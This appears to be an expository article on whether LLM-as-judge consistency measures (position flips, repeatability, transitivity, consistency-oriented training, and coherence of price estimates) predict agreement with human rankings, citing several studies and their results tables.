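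Giving the same answer repeatedly is even weaker evidence. Of the judges that *Reliability without Validity* tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992 out of 1. But it also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges and the third-lowest accuracy on JudgeBench. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models score each answer three times. Llama-3-8B gave exactly the same score 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but Llama's scores were further from human ratings. On mathematics, the correlation with those ratings was 0.03 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen.

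### Why errors on close pairs matter less

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker argue that the usual consistency scores give too much weight to pairs that hardly affect the final ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better option wins 55% of the time when the score gap is 0.2, so a verdict for the other option is unsurprising. When the gap is 3, the better option wins 95% of the time, and a verdict for the other option is strong evidence of a mistake. Even for a good judge, flips are therefore normal on close pairs but not on distant ones.

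The gap between two options' Bradley–Terry scores shows how surprising a wrong verdict between them is, but not how much it harms the ranking. In a full round robin, the scores rank the options by number of wins, and a wrong verdict moves one win from one option to the other, however far apart the two are. The harm from wrong verdicts depends on whether they cancel out.

Suppose two judges each compare every pair of seven answers, and each gets 6 of the 21 pairs wrong. One judge is wrong on all six pairs that are adjacent in the correct ranking, and the other is wrong on the six pairs that are furthest apart in it.

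| Answer, from best to worst | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without errors | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wins with errors on neighbours | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wins with errors on distant pairs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Errors on neighbouring answers mostly cancel, because an answer in the middle wrongly loses to the one below it and wrongly beats the one above it. Errors on distant pairs all move wins from better answers to worse ones, which in this case leaves all seven answers tied. Both judges agree with the correct order on 71% of pairs, so only the number of cycles distinguishes them here. The errors on neighbours create 5 circular triads, while the errors on distant pairs create 14, the maximum for seven options.

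Brocai and Becker ran a simulation based on the same idea. They generated human verdicts from the Bradley–Terry model, then created judges that agreed with exactly 60% of them. The judges differed only in which verdicts they disagreed with. As the disagreements shifted towards distant pairs, the judges' rankings became much less accurate.

The result held under other assumptions, but the effect was smaller when judges guessed on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing. It also shrank as agreement rose, because all the rankings were then nearly correct. Many real judges agree with people on more than 60% of pairs, so the effect should usually be smaller for them.

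### Six judges and two collections of school texts

Brocai and Becker then tested GPT-5.4 nano and mini, Ministral 3 3B and 14B, and Gemma 3 4B and 12B on two collections of texts. CLEAR contained 200 reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and ASAP 2.0 contained 200 student essays with human grades from 1 to 6. Each model judged each pair of texts in both orders, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with the human one.

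The table shows how well each consistency measure predicted the accuracy of the ranking across 12 results, one for each combination of six judges and two collections. Close pairs are the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in human ratings, and distant pairs are the quarter with the largest. The p-values are corrected for testing five measures.

| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy | p-value |
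|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both orders, all pairs | 0.559 | 0.198 |
| Same winner in both orders, close pairs | 0.245 | 0.892 |
| Same winner in both orders, distant pairs | 0.897 | 0.001 |
| Share of flips that favour the first option | 0.126 | 0.892 |
| Share of triads that violate transitivity | −0.608 | 0.174 |

Only consistency on distant pairs was a significant predictor. The most striking case was Gemma 3 4B, which named the same winner in both orders on 22% of the CLEAR pairs and picked the first option on all the others. GPT-5.4 nano named the same winner on 78%. Yet their rankings were almost equally accurate, correlating with the human ranking at 0.676 and 0.691. On the essays, the correlations were 0.668 and 0.677.

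Gemma could do this because its flips cancelled out when the researchers combined the verdicts from both orders, and its remaining verdicts were informative. It was more consistent on distant pairs (46%) than on close ones (9%). A developer who presented each pair in only one order would not get this benefit.

None of the judges produced any cycles, so the weak result for transitivity is little evidence about them. Most violations were triads with two ties and one preference, and the ties came from flipped verdicts. The violation rate therefore mostly measured flips again, and its correlation with flips was 0.93.

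Twelve results are too few to show that overall consistency is a poor predictor. A rough 95% confidence interval for its correlation runs from about 0 to 0.86, which includes the 0.80 that Feng and colleagues found on LLMBar. The p-value for transitivity would have been about 0.04 without the correction. The results are also not independent, because each judge appears twice. The judges were mostly small models, and all the texts came from education, so the findings may not apply to chatbot answers.

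Consistency on distant pairs also partly measures agreement with people, because human ratings determine which pairs count as distant. If a judge sees little difference between two essays that teachers grade far apart, it may flip on that pair, and its ranking will also differ from theirs. Part of the correlation of 0.897 therefore comes from how the measure is defined. Testers also need human ratings to calculate this measure, whereas a main attraction of consistency tests is avoiding that need.

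### When close pairs decide the result

On a leaderboard of the best current models, nearly every pair may be close in quality, so a small bias could decide which model ranks higher. The same problem arises when a judge picks the best of several answers from one model or supplies rewards for training. Feng and colleagues designed their hard set to represent these uses.

Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and tasks become harder. They also argue that a judge that does well on distant pairs but decides close ones by length is much better than a judge with the opposite pattern. That is true for a varied set of answers, but the first judge may be the worse choice for a leaderboard of similar systems.

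For example, suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of the longer answer. If the shorter answer is better by 3, it still wins 92% of the time. If it is better by only 0.2, it wins 43% of the time, so the longer answer ranks higher despite being worse. Averaging over thousands of questions won't correct this if one system always writes longer answers. The swap test won't reveal it either, because the bonus doesn't depend on the display order.

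### Training judges to be consistent

Comparing existing judges cannot show whether making a judge more consistent also makes it more accurate. Two experiments tested this by changing the data used to train judges.

Liu and colleagues used REPAIR to make training data consistent in their experiment on reversed questions. The method ranks the summaries of each source text by their wins minus their losses, divided by their number of comparisons, and creates new comparisons that agree with that order.

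The human comparisons were already almost free of cycles, so the researchers flipped 10% of them at random before applying REPAIR. They trained Llama-3-8B once on the flipped data and once on the repaired data. Because REPAIR had doubled the number of comparisons, they ran a second experiment with equal amounts of data.

| Training data | Sets of five without a cycle (%) | Same winner after a swap (%) | Agreement with people (%) |
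|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 91.9 | 88.4 | 70.3 |
| Repaired | 95.4 | 91.2 | 70.1 |
| Flipped, second experiment | 92.4 | 79.6 | 71.3 |
| Repaired, same amount of data | 96.3 | 88.9 | 69.1 |

Consistency rose in both experiments, but agreement with people stayed about the same in the first and fell by 2.2 points in the second. Small differences in the table are unreliable, since models trained on the same flipped data scored 88.4% and 79.6% on the swap test.

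Consistency may help more when a program relies on it to make fewer comparisons. Liu and colleagues tested this with PairS, which ranks options by merge sort. Merge sort orders small groups, then merges them by repeatedly comparing the top remaining option from each. For ten options, it needs at most 25 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 45. It skips the rest by assuming transitivity, so one wrong verdict can misplace several options.

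On search passages, training on repaired data raised the rank correlation between the sorted order and the reference order from 0.581 to 0.610, but pairwise agreement with the reference hardly changed (74.7% and 75.0%). GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the reference order, so the experiment shows better agreement with another model, not necessarily with people.

A comparison of five untrained models gives weaker support. Liu and colleagues note that Phi-3-mini sorted summaries slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo despite agreeing with people slightly less often, and they attribute this to its better transitivity. But the correlations were nearly identical, at 0.339 and 0.335. Mistral-7B had the second-best transitivity of the five and the worst sorting result. Across all five models, the rank correlation with sorting quality was 0.9 for agreement with people and 0.3 for transitivity.

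REPAIR's benefits could come entirely from removing noise. The researchers added errors by flipping comparisons at random, and a method that finds a common ranking will undo some of those flips. They did not train a model on the original, unflipped comparisons. If that model had performed as well as the one trained on repaired data, clean labels alone would have been enough to explain the benefits.

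Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, removed contradictory data instead of replacing it. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare answers from 14 models in both display orders, and used its verdicts to train the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Their filter removed about 20% of the data. It finds groups of answers whose verdicts form a loop, ranks the answers in each group by number of wins, and deletes every verdict that conflicts with this ranking.

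Inconsistency here is the share of answers that belong to such a group. On average, filtering lowered it from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, or about four of the roughly 650 test questions. The filtered model was also more consistent than Qwen2.5-Max, whose inconsistency was 68.0%, but it agreed with people less often (67.1% against 68.9%).

Deleting a random 20% of the data did not produce the same gain in consistency, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. Removing noise could still be the cause, because verdicts that conflict with most of the others are more likely to be mistakes. The filter also deletes at least one of the two verdicts whenever Qwen2.5-Max flipped on a pair, which reduces position bias in the training data. An experiment that deleted only flipped verdicts would show how much of the improvement comes from resolving contradictions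 between different pairs.

### Consistent order, inconsistent amounts

Some programs ask a judge how much better one option is than another, and transitive verdicts don't guarantee coherent answers to that question. The representation theorem covers only the order of the options, not the size of the differences. Suppose a judge says that A is worth $10 more than B, B is worth $10 more than C, and A is worth $5 more than C. These preferences are transitive, but the amounts are inconsistent, because the first two imply that A is worth $20 more than C.

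Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested such amounts with six models. Each model read a short description of a person's priorities, such as keeping the fare low, and answered two types of question about flights, apartments or hotel rooms. In one, it estimated the most the person would pay for a single item. In the other, it saw two offers with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, and the researchers compared the average answers.

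Their path test compares the direct answer for two offers with the sum of the answers along a route through a third offer, as in the example with A, B and C. Their other test compares the answers about each offer separately with the direct answer for the pair. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for flight A, which costs $220, and up to $400 for flight B, which costs $360. The traveller would gain $80 from A and $40 from B, so B would have to be $40 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model's direct answer is $15, the two results differ by $25.

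The table gives the share of comparisons in which the difference was statistically significant. For a perfectly coherent model, this would be about 5%. A reversal means that the model significantly favoured different offers in the two types of question. The last three columns show the average error that remained after fitting the best possible set of values, as a percentage of the listed prices.

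| Model | Path test failed (%) | Question types disagreed (%) | Reversals between question types (%) | Error, flights (%) | Error, apartments (%) | Error, hotels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8 | 85.4 | 12.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1 | 77.1 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5 | 83.3 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6 | 64.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 23.2 |
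| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2 | 87.5 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2 | 41.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 44.9 |

The amounts were often inconsistent, but the inconsistencies rarely reversed the choice. For flights and apartments, the errors were also small, and with 15 answers per question, even a small discrepancy can be statistically significant. Such errors would seldom affect a program that only needs to know which offer is better, but they could easily affect one that decides whether an upgrade is worth $40.

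A lower failure rate doesn't mean a model is more coherent. Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest error for hotels, probably because its answers varied more between repeats. This variation makes a discrepancy harder to distinguish from chance and also adds to the measured error.

The hotel errors are not directly comparable with the others. For hotels, the researchers fitted only three values, one per room, to 23 average answers, compared with 19 values to 38 answers for flights. The rooms differed only in their star rating, and each appeared at $100, $550 and $1,000. A model may reasonably infer that a $1,000 room is better than a $100 room with the same rating, but the test assumes that price is no indication of quality.

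Small discrepancies can add up over several steps. In a separate check, Ford and colleagues divided a single change, such as a longer flight, into smaller steps and added up the answers. GPT-OSS 120B's total differed from its direct answer by an average of 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with 16 steps. The other five models also had larger errors with 16 steps than with two, but the check covered only four such changes.

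Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay. The results therefore don't show whether the models are less coherent than the people they stand in for, or which type of question comes closer to what a person wants.
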